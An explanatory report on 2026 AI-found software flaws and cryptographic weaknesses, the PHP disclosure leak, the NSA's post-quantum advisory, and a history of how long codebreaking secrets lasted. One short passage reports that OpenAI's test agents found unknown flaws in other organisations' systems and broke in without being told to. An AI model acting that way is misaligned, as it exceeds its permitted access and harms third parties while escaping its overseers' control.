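In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, almost always without human help. Anthropic gave access only to selected partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

The findings have mostly held up. Independent firms assessed 1,752 of them and confirmed 90.6 per cent, according to *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence up to November. Some were in code that experts had examined for years. OpenAI's models found similar flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 23 years. Across all software whose age Lbath and colleagues could establish, reports of severe flaws at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as frequent in 2026 as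 in 2025. Intelligence agencies probably held some of these flaws and have now lost them as an unintended side effect.

AI's contribution to the general increase is harder to estimate. The public list of known flaws grew 2.3 times as fast in 2026 as in 2025, but fewer than 3 per cent of the new entries name an AI system as the finder. Many people may not mention that they used AI.

Repair has been slower than discovery. Joos (2026) reports that by the middle of the year Project Glasswing had produced more than 23,000 findings but only 126 published entries. Some of the rest will turn out to be false, trivial or duplicates, but Anthropic, its partners and the software's developers must still be holding thousands of real flaws that the public does not know about. They are keeping these flaws secret in order to fix them, which is a much better reason than the NSA had, but the collection would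 be just as useful to a thief. Lbath and colleagues found that the median time from report to fix in one large disclosure programme had stayed between 96 and 119 days every year since 2016.

Attackers have so far used few of the flaws that AI found. The security company VulnCheck counted 1,061 such flaws in the first half of 2026 and confirmed attacks on 14, or 1.3 per cent, about the same share as for flaws in general. It also found that attacks came sooner, a median of 80 days after disclosure compared with 120 the year before. Lbath and colleagues saw no noticeable change, but they used different records. Both findings cover only detected attacks.

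Restricting access to a model protects its discoveries only until other models can make them too. Lbath and colleagues estimated when an AI system could first find real flaws unaided with most of its reports correct, and when one could first do so with an expert's accuracy. Publicly available systems reached the first milestone about five months later and the second about nine months later. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, took about ten and fourteen months. These dates are uncertain by several months. By November 2026, no publicly available system had matched Mythos Preview on code that experts had already checked thoroughly.

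A company may also lose control of a flaw because its own model uses it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing found previously unknown flaws in other organisations' systems and used them to break in, though no human had told them to. One of the victims, the AI company Hugging Face, confirmed this.

### Rediscovery in 2026

No public study has measured a yearly rediscovery rate for 2025 or 2026. Lbath and colleagues still cited RAND's 5.7 per cent in November 2026. Other evidence suggests that the rate has risen, but none of it can replace RAND's figure.

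Some of the evidence comes from laboratory tests. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026), several models searched the core of Windows and found 70 different flaws that still worked on a recent version. Only 16 of these, or 23 per cent, were found by more than one model. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three other models three attempts each at six flaws linked to Mythos. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found three, Claude Opus 4.7 found one, and the open-weight Kimi K2 found none.

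Cheap models did better when researchers told them where to look. *HoF-Bench* (2026) gave ten such models the files in which AI had already found flaws. Together the models found most of the flaws again, though no single run found most of them, and repeating the search or switching models kept revealing more. This test makes rediscovery look easier than it is, because finding the right file is a large part of the work. The other two tests allowed the models little repetition, whereas thousands of people searching the same program would get many more tries.

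Developers who receive the reports describe a good deal of overlap. In April, Greg KH (2026) wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, a discussion on a security mailing list, that different groups were reporting the same Linux kernel flaws within the few days it took to fix them. Clemens Lang of the software company Red Hat had noticed the same thing. In May, Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing program Samba, told the list that "maybe a third" of Samba's valid security flaws had been reported more than once. This is well over twice the overall share that Herr and colleagues found using the same kind of measure, but it is one developer's impression of one project.

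OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that OpenAI staff found a flaw in Firefox while testing GPT-5.5, and that Mozilla fixed it two days before a hacking contest in Berlin. Five of the six teams that had entered to attack Firefox then withdrew, which OpenAI attributes to the fix. If that is right, several teams had independently found the same flaw and were saving it for the prize.

These reports led some people on the mailing list to question coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells those who can fix it before telling the public. One participant argued that flaws found by language models "should be considered already publicly known", so there was little point in keeping them secret. Bagnall argued for continuing to coordinate at least the fixes, because AI also makes it easier to work out an attack from a published fix. It therefore matters more that everyone can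 install the fix at the same time.

### The PHP leak

An estimated 70 per cent of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026 its developers released urgent fixes for two flaws that could let an attacker take over a site. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that an outside audit had pointed to one of them in 2024. Nobody knew then how dangerous it could be, and the developers could not agree on a fix that would not break other people's software, so work repeatedly stalled.

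The security firm Calif reported both flaws on 11 August 2026. It had identified one with GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Patch the Planet*, OpenAI's account of the response. Another firm, Wiz, found both independently, as did OpenAI and the firm Trail of Bits in audits. Two years of delay had done little harm while the flaw seemed minor, but within a few months several groups using AI had recognised how serious it was.

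The people preparing the fixes kept the secret for about ten weeks, though they had to tell more and more organisations, including PHP distributors that needed the repaired version in advance. Rumours appeared on social media two days before the release. Calif then published a video of its attack by mistake, and copies circulated after it deleted the original. The PHP Foundation, which pays for much of the language's development, brought its announcement forward by a day, before the fix was ready to install. According to the foundation, the distributor Chainguard released the repaired software early on the 21st, ahead of everyone else, which allowed attackers to study it while most users were still waiting. Chainguard did not answer Greig's questions about this.

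Many organisations took their websites offline until they could install the fix. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation limited access to theirs (Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*). By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK had found no reports of mass attacks. OpenAI drew up a five-stage plan for handling such flaws, under which a program's maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first (Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*).

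*PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also said AI had found the flaws before attackers did. That may be true, but InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) mentions that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them four days before the release. That was about two days before the rumours started. Somebody may have leaked the secret earlier than the foundation realised, or an attacker may have found the flaws independently, perhaps with their own AI model.

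## The weaknesses that unreleased AI models found in 2026

The PHP developers could repair their flaws with an update because the mistakes were in one program. A weakness in the mathematics of an encryption method affects every program that uses it, even one written without mistakes, and the only complete repair is to switch to a different method. Claude Mythos Preview worked out attacks on two such methods with little human help, and Anthropic published the attacks in July 2026. Neither attack put anyone's data at risk. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that they had found weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet, but withheld the details.

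### HAWK

HAWK is a method for signing digital messages. A team that included the Leiden mathematician Léo Ducas designed it to resist quantum computers. It uses lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) explains that HAWK starts from a highly structured lattice and disguises it. A forger has to recognise that the disguised lattice and the original are the same shape seen in different ways.

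NIST was considering HAWK as a future standard because it was fast and needed only whole-number arithmetic. Its signatures were just 555 bytes long. HAWK entered the third round of NIST's competition on 14 May 2026, according to *On AI & Cryptanalysis*, a talk by Tampere University cryptographer Saarinen (2026).

The Anthropic researcher who directed the attack had a background in theoretical computer science but was not a lattice expert. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes several copies of the model reading the literature, running experiments and sending each other messages. One copy rejected the decisive idea too early, but a second pursued it, and the two eventually agreed that it worked. The model had found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited. Earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry would allow an attack, but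 did not know whether anyone could find one in HAWK. The work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000.

The attack weakened HAWK but did not make it breakable in practice. Qtonic Quantum (2026), a company that sells cryptographic audits, collected the estimates from NIST's public mailing list. The work needed to recover a key fell from about 2¹⁵⁰ operations to 2¹⁰⁸ for HAWK-512, and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸² for HAWK-1024. No computer could carry out either attack. For HAWK-256, which the designers published only as a practice target, it fell from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, about 67 million times less work, and Anthropic recovered one of its keys in a few hours on a single server. Anthropic's description of the attack as cutting HAWK's key strength in half is rough, since by these estimates the exponents fell by 28 to 41 per cent.

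Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. A cryptographer on the mailing list confirmed it within about five hours, and the designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the announcement. NIST's *Round 3 Additional Signatures* records the withdrawal. The speed is a little misleading, because the designers had already had weeks to check the mathematics.

Doubling HAWK's parameters would have restored its strength, but HAWK would then have lost the speed and small size that made it attractive. Its largest version was already about as bulky as ML-DSA-44, a version of a post-quantum standard that NIST had adopted. Ducas told Leiden University that the team had deliberately pushed for efficiency and gone "one step too far". The attack did not apply to the adopted standards.

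### Who else was close

Cryptographers disagreed about how much the model had achieved. Cong Ling, who had attacked HAWK himself, told NIST's mailing list that "AI has beaten humans at cryptanalysis". Ducas was more reserved, saying that three or four earlier attacks had come very close and that finding the right direction is harder than taking the last step. His colleague Daan van Gent, who had worked on one of those attacks, thought in hindsight that only one modest step had been missing. Saarinen pointed out that the HAWK team knew most of the attack's ingredients.

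Others were looking for that step at the same time. On 25 June, Ling and three colleagues published an attack that they believed would break HAWK efficiently at any key size if four plausible assumptions held. Saarinen tested it for two days with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. A crucial stage succeeded in 17 of 2,467 trials on a toy version and in none of 51 at twice the size, and one of the assumptions turned out to be wrong. On 17 July, another researcher used GPT-5.6 to draft a different attack, which was sound but weaker than Anthropic's.

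On 30 July, two days after Anthropic's announcement, two researchers in Bordeaux, Mureau and Pellet-Mary (2026), submitted *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk* to a public archive. This was probably the human result that Ducas said had come "later that week". Two days is very little time to produce such a paper, so they had probably begun before they heard of Anthropic's attack.

Both papers turn the recovery of a HAWK key into a search for the shortest vector in a lattice, which becomes exponentially harder as the number of dimensions grows. For HAWK-512, the best earlier method of this kind needed lattices of 513 dimensions. Mureau and Pellet-Mary lowered this to 385, and Straznickas and Weis lowered it to 257 in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1*, the paper on Anthropic's attack.

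If Anthropic had kept its attack on HAWK secret in June, another group might still have matched it. Nobody else is known to have done so before it was published, but two other groups had weaker attacks within two months. GCHQ was years ahead with public-key cryptography, but few outsiders were working on that problem in 1970, whereas HAWK was in a public competition and its designers had invited attacks.

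### AES and the problem of checking

Anthropic's other main result concerned the Advanced Encryption Standard, or AES, which replaced DES in 2001 and now encrypts most of the world's data. AES-128 scrambles a message in ten rounds, and Mythos Preview improved the best known attack on a seven-round version. Cryptographers often study shortened ciphers to gauge the full cipher's safety margin, as Biham and Shamir did when they broke eight rounds of DES.

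The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best but still far from practical, because an attacker would first have to get the target to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ (about 40 million trillion trillion) messages of the attacker's choosing. The cryptographer Matthew Green called the result a modest improvement on work from 2013 and judged it much less interesting than the one on HAWK (Green (2026), in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results*).

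At first the model made no serious attempt to find the attack, because it treated progress on such a heavily studied cipher as impossible. A researcher told it to look for new ideas, and over the next three days sent it three short messages, mostly to stop it from choosing easier problems. It then found the main idea and refined the attack over the following days.

The model needed about a week for the AES attack, but two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to be confident it was correct. They could check the HAWK attack by running it to see whether it produced the key, but nobody can run the AES attack, so they had to follow the argument on paper. Green thinks checking is now the bottleneck, because models are even better at producing results that only look right. A company that uses AI to find a serious weakness may therefore not know for weeks whether the weakness is real, and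 it may need outside experts to check.

Anthropic also reported early results on other ciphers, including a practical attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. The best previous attack had been far from practical. Anthropic said it had begun auditing further schemes. It had shown its findings to the US government and industry partners before publishing. It also asked how researchers should react if a model found a weakness with an immediate real-world effect, and within a few months it had a finding serious enough to raise that question.

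### The rumours of November

In November 2026, rumours spread online that AI had made a breakthrough against encryption. Some mathematicians and security experts wondered whether AI would soon settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem whose solution is easy to check is also easy to solve. If the answer were yes, much of modern cryptography could fail.

On 30 November Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a new theoretical attack on the lattice mathematics behind two post-quantum standards. A newly formed panel of independent cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the attack would take far more computing power than existing ones, which are already impractical. Sabin (2026) writes in *NSA urges immediate encryption upgrade after private AI warnings* that the earlier rumours had proved overblown.

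Anthropic and OpenAI had also found something else, which they had reported to the US government but not to the public. So for about two days, an outsider could reasonably have concluded that the rumours were an exaggerated version of the lattice result.

### The warning of 2 December

On 2 December the NSA told the owners and suppliers of national security systems, which handle the American government's most sensitive information, to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography. It said AI companies had disclosed recent discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It did not name the companies or the affected cryptographic systems.

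The NSA published a technical advisory the same day. It also issued a statement for a wider audience, together with the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president, and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA. Eight technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, publicly supported the call within hours.

The government's two descriptions of the danger seem to conflict. The NSA wrote in its press release that the discoveries, "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing", presented "a significant threat". The three agencies wrote in the joint statement that the recent advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat".

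A weakness that nobody can exploit today is a serious threat to a secret that must last for decades, but it hardly matters to someone paying for groceries. The press release was for people who guard long-lived secrets. The NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. The Americans did this with Soviet wartime messages, which were still exposing spies years after they were sent.

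The joint statement rules out only a threat that is both immediate and widespread. The cryptography engineer Valsorda (2026) points out in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that this leaves room for a threat that is immediate but not widespread, if only a few organisations could carry out the attack. Later denials were simpler. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said the discovery posed no immediate threat, and the companies said the same on 5 December. None of them published anything that would let outsiders check.

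### How Valsorda read the advisory

Filippo Valsorda published his analysis within hours of the advisory. He inferred which systems were affected from the NSA's lists of what to replace and what to use instead.

He first ruled out a weakness in the post-quantum standards. The NSA was telling everyone to move at once to post-quantum cryptography, by which it means ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for signatures. It would hardly do that if it had just learned to distrust those methods. He also ruled out a breakthrough that needed a quantum computer, because the NSA had not mentioned any progress in building one.

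The best clue was a list of methods that organisations should look for in their systems. It included every elliptic curve except two large ones, P-384 and P-521, so it covered P-256, one of the most widely used curves, which the NSA had dropped from its recommendations in 2015. The list also included EdDSA signatures, which commonly use another popular curve, Curve25519. Both curves work with numbers of about 256 bits. Also on the list was pairing-based cryptography, which mostly uses curves of a similar strength.

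RSA was not on the list. The NSA suggested 3,072-bit RSA or P-384 as a temporary measure for organisations that could not yet install post-quantum signatures, and accepted 2,048-bit RSA for some old equipment. Valsorda concluded that 256-bit elliptic curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought".

The list alone would not prove this. The NSA was asking about methods missing from its approved lists, and P-256 had been missing for eleven years. An official in a hurry could have copied the old rules without meaning to hint at anything. The list also included methods that almost everyone had already abandoned.

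The treatment of RSA is harder to explain as routine. A 2,048-bit RSA key is somewhat weaker than P-256 against publicly known attacks. An agency that tolerates such keys, even as an exception for old equipment, while telling people to track down uses of P-256 probably has a particular reason to worry about that curve.

The NSA also accepted hybrid key exchange, which it had previously discouraged. A hybrid combines an older method with a post-quantum one, so an attacker must break both. The most widely available hybrid pairs Curve25519 with ML-KEM. Valsorda took the NSA's change as a sign of how urgent it considered the move. Accepting hybrids does not contradict his conclusion about the curves, since ML-KEM would still protect the messages if Curve25519 failed.

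### The companies' statement of 5 December

Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed on Saturday 5 December that they were the source of the discoveries. They said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers had "separately found weaknesses" in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always existed. They did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers of 30 November.

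The companies said they had promptly reported the weaknesses to the government and had consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They had restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery. They were also strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

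Both companies will move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now, and their critical systems sooner. American and British authorities had aimed to finish the transition by the start of 2031, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC News, *AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI find weaknesses* (2026). Google had recommended 2029.

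These are the best-established facts about the case, since named organisations have stated them publicly. But the organisations coordinated what they would disclose, and outsiders cannot check some of the claims. We can't judge whether "promptly" is accurate without the date of discovery. We also can't tell how long the NSA, whose job includes reading foreign messages, knew about the weaknesses before it warned anyone else.

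The closest thing to a second opinion came from Whitehouse in Britain, who told the *Financial Times*, "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid" (quoted in Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). But he was not an independent judge, because his organisation is part of GCHQ and had heard about the discovery from the NSA.

It is also unclear whether the two companies that "separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography" found the same weakness, related ones or quite different ones. Whitehouse spoke of a single discovery, which suggests that they found the same one. If so, the second company made a major cryptographic discovery within months of the first, which would be the clearest sign yet that such secrets no longer last long. But the two teams would not have been entirely independent, because their models were probably trained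 on many of the same published papers.

The companies wrote that researchers found the weaknesses "while testing unreleased models", which does not specify how much of the work the models did. Many headlines nevertheless credited the models with the discovery. Anthropic published the researcher's role, the running time and the cost for HAWK, but has published none of these for the later findings.

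### What unnamed sources have added

No company or government has publicly named the affected method. Volz and Savage (2026), in *NSA teme que IA coloque em risco um dos pilares da segurança digital*, the Brazilian version of a *New York Times* report of 8 December, say only that the discoveries involve a common internet encryption standard and have caused concern inside the Trump administration. Both elliptic curves and RSA fit that description. But Wang (2026), in the blog post *Did AI rediscover a cryptographic attack NSA had known since 2015?*, says the *Financial Times* had indicated on 3 December that RSA was not affected. Wang also notes that Google's Chrome browser is dropping certificates that use P-256. These reports support Valsorda's reading, but it remains an inference.

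Reuters reported on 6 December, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the NSA was considering "sweeping restrictions" on AI companies' cryptography research (Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work*, 2026). Under two of the possible rules, described in The Jerusalem Post's copy of the story, *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, people doing sensitive cryptography work would need security clearances, and ordinary customers would find it harder to use commercial AI to look for weaknesses in encryption. Faisal's summary of the story, *NSA Weighs Security Clearances for AI Code-Breaking* (2026), says the NSA would also get a first look at any significant finding.

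The same sources told Reuters that three companies had already paused such research at the NSA's request. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's had nearly stopped in November. The news site The Information had reported OpenAI's pause on 30 November, the day of the lattice announcement.

If Anthropic did stop in October, it had probably found something important by then, and the secret would have lasted at least a month before the NSA's warning. This is a guess from timing, and such guesses have misled people in this field before. The NSA might instead have asked for a pause because of the general speed of progress, as Anthropic had been publishing attacks since July. The pause also doesn't have to contradict the joint statement, in which the companies defend testing their models' cryptographic abilities, because they could keep testing what a new model can do without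 trying to extend an attack.

These controls are only proposals, and it is unclear what legal power the NSA would use to enforce them. Large companies and independent experts quickly objected that they would harm national security, according to *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026). The proposals go much further than the voluntary review of papers that the NSA agreed on with universities after Bobby Inman's 1979 speech. Controls on AI might have more effect at first, because only a handful of companies have the strongest models and those companies already work closely with the government. The controls would have no direct effect on a laboratory in China.

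Researchers had complained about restrictions before December. In August, Saarinen told a workshop that closed American models often hindered his cryptography research. The restrictions reminded him of the American government's attempts to control cryptography in the 1990s, and he called for powerful open models. A model that refuses to help attackers may also refuse to help the people who test encryption methods before the public relies on them.

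### Whether the NSA already knew

In his post of 4 December, Andy Wang argues that the NSA had known of a weakness in 256-bit elliptic curves since 2015 at the latest, and he suspects that the AI companies had rediscovered it. On this theory, the agency kept quiet while the weakness was useful for surveillance, and spoke up once AI models had shown that others could find it too. If he is right, the NSA may have been able to read some of the traffic of widely used browsers and messaging apps for years, because many of them relied on Curve25519.

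Wang's main evidence is that in 2015 the NSA dropped P-256 from its advice but allowed RSA keys that were no stronger. The agency cited the future threat from quantum computers. Wang objects that a large quantum computer would break RSA too, so that threat could not explain why the agency became stricter about elliptic curves and more relaxed about RSA.

Wang finds the same pattern in 2026. A surprising new attack usually improves quickly once people start working on it, so an agency that had just heard of one should have worried about P-384 too. The NSA still recommended P-384 as a stopgap, which suggests to Wang that the agency had studied the weakness for years and knew its limits. He adds that Alfred Menezes, who doubted in 2015 that the NSA could break elliptic curves, now suspects the same thing.

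Most of this has ordinary explanations. In 2015 the NSA may have wanted, as it said, to spare its suppliers two expensive upgrades in a row. In 2026 it needed to name a temporary replacement that organisations could install at once, and P-384 and RSA were already on its approved list. It had also had time to examine the companies' findings before it issued its advice. Google could have learned enough from the companies or the government to drop P-256, even if nobody knew of the weakness in 2015.

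The NSA's old dislike of hybrids can support either side. Wang thinks the agency saw no point in adding a curve it knew was weak. Valsorda thinks the agency's acceptance of hybrids in December makes its original explanation, that it preferred simpler systems, more believable.

Whitehouse's statement that the discovery is "new" is the most direct evidence against Wang. It would be stronger evidence if it came from someone outside the intelligence agencies, because GCHQ works closely with the NSA and might have shared such a secret. "New" could also mean only that somebody made the discovery recently.

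The objection that Menezes and Neal Koblitz made in 2015 also applies to Wang's theory, since foreign mathematicians might have found the same weakness and used it against Americans. But the agency accepted a similar risk with EternalBlue, so the objection makes Wang's theory less likely without ruling it out.

A separate suspicion, that the NSA deliberately chose weak curves in the 1990s, is now less plausible. On 16 October Anthropic announced that it had reconstructed the unexplained starting numbers behind NIST's curves. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The New Crypto Wars*, reports that these numbers came from an ordinary random-number generator started from the time of day, which makes it less likely that someone searched for numbers that gave a weak curve. Some questions about their origin remain. If Valsorda is right that Curve25519 is affected, the NSA's choice of numbers cannot be the whole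 explanation, because Daniel Bernstein designed that curve without the agency's help.

This does not count against Wang's accusation that the NSA found a natural weakness and kept it secret. His theory fits the public facts, but so does the simpler account that the NSA learned of the weakness from the companies. An internal NSA document from before 2026 that described the weakness would prove him right, but the public might not see it for a long time. GCHQ waited 27 years to reveal that it had thought of public-key cryptography first, even though revealing this would not have exposed any surveillance.

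## How long the secrets lasted and what ended them

The table compares twenty secret breaks, flaws and discoveries for which enough dates are known, though hardly any has a complete set. A question mark means that a date or cause is disputed or inferred. The table omits the weaknesses announced in December 2026 because the companies have not said when they found them.

| Secret (holder) | Break | End of useful life | Target's discovery | Rediscovery | Public disclosure | What ended the holder's advantage |
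|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German naval codes (Britain) | Nov 1914 | 1918 | 1923? | none known | 1923 | Germany's defeat |
| German diplomatic codes (Britain) | by Jan 1917 | 1917–19? | 1917?, by 1927 | German army, 1917? | 1925 | target's own codebreakers? |
| Soviet diplomatic ciphers (Britain) | by 1920 | 1927 | by 1927 | none known | 1927, hints from 1920 | official disclosure |
| Enigma (Poland, then the Allies) | end of 1932 | 1945 | 1974 | German naval officer, 1944 | 1974 | Germany's defeat |
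| Lorenz (Britain) | 1942 | 1945 | unknown | none known | 1975–2000, in stages | Germany's defeat |
| British naval codes (Germany) | by Apr 1940 | Aug 1940 | none known | none known | unknown | routine change? |
| Naval Cypher No. 3 (Germany) | Mar 1942? | June 1943 | Nov 1942?, May 1943 | none known | unknown | target's own codebreakers |
| US attaché code (Italy, Germany) | autumn 1941 | June 1942 | June 1942 | Germany, July 1941? | unknown | codebreakers of the target's ally |
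| Purple (US) | 1940 | 1945 | 1945? | none known | 1945 | Japan's defeat |
| JN-25 (US) | Mar 1942 | 1945 | unknown | none known | 1942, 1945 or 1967 | Japan's defeat |
| Japanese attachés' code (US) | unknown | by 1943 | none known | none known | 1945 | burglary that alarmed Japan |
| Soviet one-time pads, Venona (US) | 1944–46 | 1945–48 | 1945–49? | none known | 1986 or 1995 | flawed pads ran out |
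| Soviet military ciphers (US, Britain) | after 1945 | 1948 | 1948? | none known | unknown | spy? |
| Crypto AG (US, West Germany) | 1970, or 1950s | 2018 | from 1976, one by one | customers and an engineer, 1976–79 | 1995 in part, 2020 | newer technology |
| Public-key methods (Britain) | 1970–74 | no target | no target | 1976–77 | 1997 | independent research |
| Differential cryptanalysis (IBM, US) | by 1974 | no known use | unknown | 1988–90 | 1990 | independent research |
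| Flaw in SHA (US) | by 1994? | no known use | 1994 | 1998 | 1998 | independent research |
| Dual_EC_DRBG (US) | by 2006 | 2013 | 2013 | possible back door, 2007 | 2013 | insider's leak |
| EternalBlue (US) | by 2012 | Mar 2017 | early 2017 | none known | Apr 2017 | theft |
| Flame's forged certificate (unconfirmed) | unknown | 2012 | 2012 | similar method, 2008 | 2012 | independent research |

Nobody has shown that GCHQ, IBM or the NSA used the three mathematical discoveries against anyone, so for those the last column lists what ended the organizations' lead over outsiders.

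### How long the breaks were useful

Thirteen of the breaks can be dated well enough to estimate roughly how long they were useful. The median, Room 40's reading of German naval codes, lasted about four years. Venona had almost no useful life by this measure, and the Axis read the American attaché's reports for about half a year. Crypto AG's secret owners exploited its machines for 48 years. The average is nearly eight years, but without Crypto AG it falls to a little over four.

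These figures overstate how long codebreakers could read enemy messages because they ignore interruptions. A break counted as lasting three years may have been several shorter ones. In 1942 the Allies lost the ability to read both the Atlantic U-boats' messages and JN-25 for months at a time. According to HyperWar, German codebreakers needed five to seven months to make good progress after the British introduced a new basic codebook, and even that depended on luck and Allied mistakes.

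Breaking a cipher also did not guarantee timely information. Deutsch mentions an Enigma setting from 26 October 1939 that the Allies did not solve until 17 January 1940.

### Who found out, and when

The secrets usually stayed hidden from the public for longer than they were useful. In the fourteen cases with both dates, the median time before the public found out was about nine years and the mean was 19. Five of the secrets lasted more than 25 years: Enigma, Lorenz, Venona, Crypto AG and GCHQ's work on public-key cryptography.

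The target sometimes knew long before the public did. The Allies changed the convoy cipher and the attaché code during the war, and Argentina learned in the 1980s that its Crypto AG machines were insecure. The gap was widest for Venona, though its dates are uncertain. Coldspur warns that the project's milestones are confusing and the official accounts unreliable. In a note included in Benson and Warner, the Venona codebreaker Cecil Phillips writes that nobody knows how or when the Soviets discovered the duplicate pads, though he believes Weisband and Philby told them. Philby had reported as early as 1944 that the British were working on Soviet ciphers.

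The public also had a clue to Venona. In July 1948, newspapers reported Elizabeth Bentley's story of a White House warning about "the Russian secret code", but the public heard almost nothing more about it for nearly thirty years.

Other targets, including Germany with Enigma, learned of the break at the same time as everyone else, or later. One reason, according to the American naval historians quoted by HyperWar, is that several offices investigate the other possible sources of a leak, which makes it harder to prove that a code is broken.

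The rediscovery column is nearly empty for wartime codes and full for mathematics, probably more because of who publishes than who makes discoveries. Academics announce the attacks they find, whereas governments keep theirs secret, as the first holder did. Deutsch notes that a 1967 history credited the Soviet Union with reading Enigma messages by 1942. If that is true, the secret had another holder for years without the public knowing.

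Disclosure dates depend heavily on government policy. *Eugene Rasor's Bibliography* summarises a 2010 article in which David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, found that the American and British Chiefs of Staff had ordered silence about the German ciphers. The official histories were therefore incomplete, though not wrong. NSA's *More Declassification?* says that by the 1980s the leaders of NSA and GCHQ had become more willing to release wartime records, and that White House orders sped up the American releases when the Cold War ended. So a secret from 1944 could come out in the 1990s even though nothing about the code had changed.

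### Counting the endings

The secrets' most common ending was the target's defeat. Five of the twenty breaks, including Enigma and JN-25, lasted until the end of the war. Independent research ended four of the secrets, all of them mathematical.

Three breaks ended without anyone trying to uncover the secret: Britain replaced its naval codes, the Soviets used up their duplicate pads, and Crypto AG's customers gained other ways to encrypt. The target's own codebreaking ended three more, if we count the German army's test of the Foreign Office cipher in 1917. Spies, leakers and thieves ended another three, though the evidence against Weisband is circumstantial. Only one break, Britain's into Soviet diplomatic telegrams, ended because Britain announced it. The remaining break ended by accident, after Americans searched Japan's embassy in Portugal.

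Several of these cases could go under another heading. Publicity over the Zimmermann telegram led to the German army's test, so Britain and the United States helped end that break themselves. With so few cases, moving two or three would change the order.

The public usually learned of a secret from the side that held it. Of the sixteen cases where it is clear how the secret became public, twelve came out through former officials, leaked papers or official releases. Outside researchers revealed three more, and thieves revealed EternalBlue.

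### Secrets missing from the count

Any average from this record leaves out the secrets that governments are still keeping, including the ones that will last longest. Suppose codebreakers made six breaks in 2000 that stay secret for 2, 4, 6, 10, 30 and 48 years, an average of just under 17 years. A historian in 2020 would know of only the first four, which lasted 5.5 years on average, and might not suspect that the other two existed. By 2035 the fifth would be public, and the historian's average would nearly double to 10.4 years.

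The average lifespan of the known secrets has already risen as more of them came out. In 1967 Kahn published a long history of codebreaking that, according to Deutsch, reported no Western success against Enigma. By then, five of the fourteen secrets with usable dates were public: the two German ones from the First World War, the Soviet telegrams, Purple and JN-25. Those five had lasted less than seven years on average. The average for all fourteen is now about 19 years, mainly because Enigma, Lorenz, Venona and Crypto AG have come out since.

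The record is also biased in the other direction, because people write books about great successes and forget breaks that soon stopped working. Suppose the same codebreakers made four more breaks in 2000, each lasting three months and leaving no record. The true average for all ten is then about 10 years. The historian in 2020 would still estimate 5.5 years, which is too low, while a historian in 2050 who knew about all six famous cases but none of the forgotten ones would estimate 17, which is too high.

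The sources mention the forgotten breaks only briefly. The Naval Historical Society of Australia gives one sentence to the British naval codes, in which Germany was reading up to 30 per cent of the messages in early 1940 before it lost access that August. The American naval history devotes whole chapters to the convoy cipher but only a short list to the other systems that Germany read, including merchant ships' codes and a message from an American Hagelin machine in 1943. For most of these, nobody has recorded when the reading began or stopped.

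The two biases do not reliably cancel out. RAND's researchers could partly address the problem for software flaws because their private collection included flaws that were still secret. Outsiders have no such list of code breaks. The figures here show that a secret can last forty years, but not how likely a new one is to last that long.

### What the long secrets had in common

Nearly everyone who had worked on Ultra kept quiet, and strict discipline at Bletchley Park may be part of the reason. Times Higher Education's review of Ratcliff's book says that those who knew about Ultra were told how important it was, so that they understood how much harm a lapse could do. But wartime discipline may not fully explain the silence, because Room 40 had also worked in wartime and its secrets were public within nine years. The veterans of the First World War had reasons to talk. Churchill was defending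 his record as a minister, and Hall helped an American lawyer.

How long a secret lasted seems to depend more on whether anyone on the holder's side gained by revealing it than on whether there was a war. Baldwin wanted to justify a break with Moscow, and Congress wanted to find out what the US government had known before Pearl Harbor. Crypto AG's owners, who would have lost both their business and their intelligence by speaking, kept quiet through decades of peace. This explanation is partly circular, though, because we tend to infer what people stood to gain from what they did.

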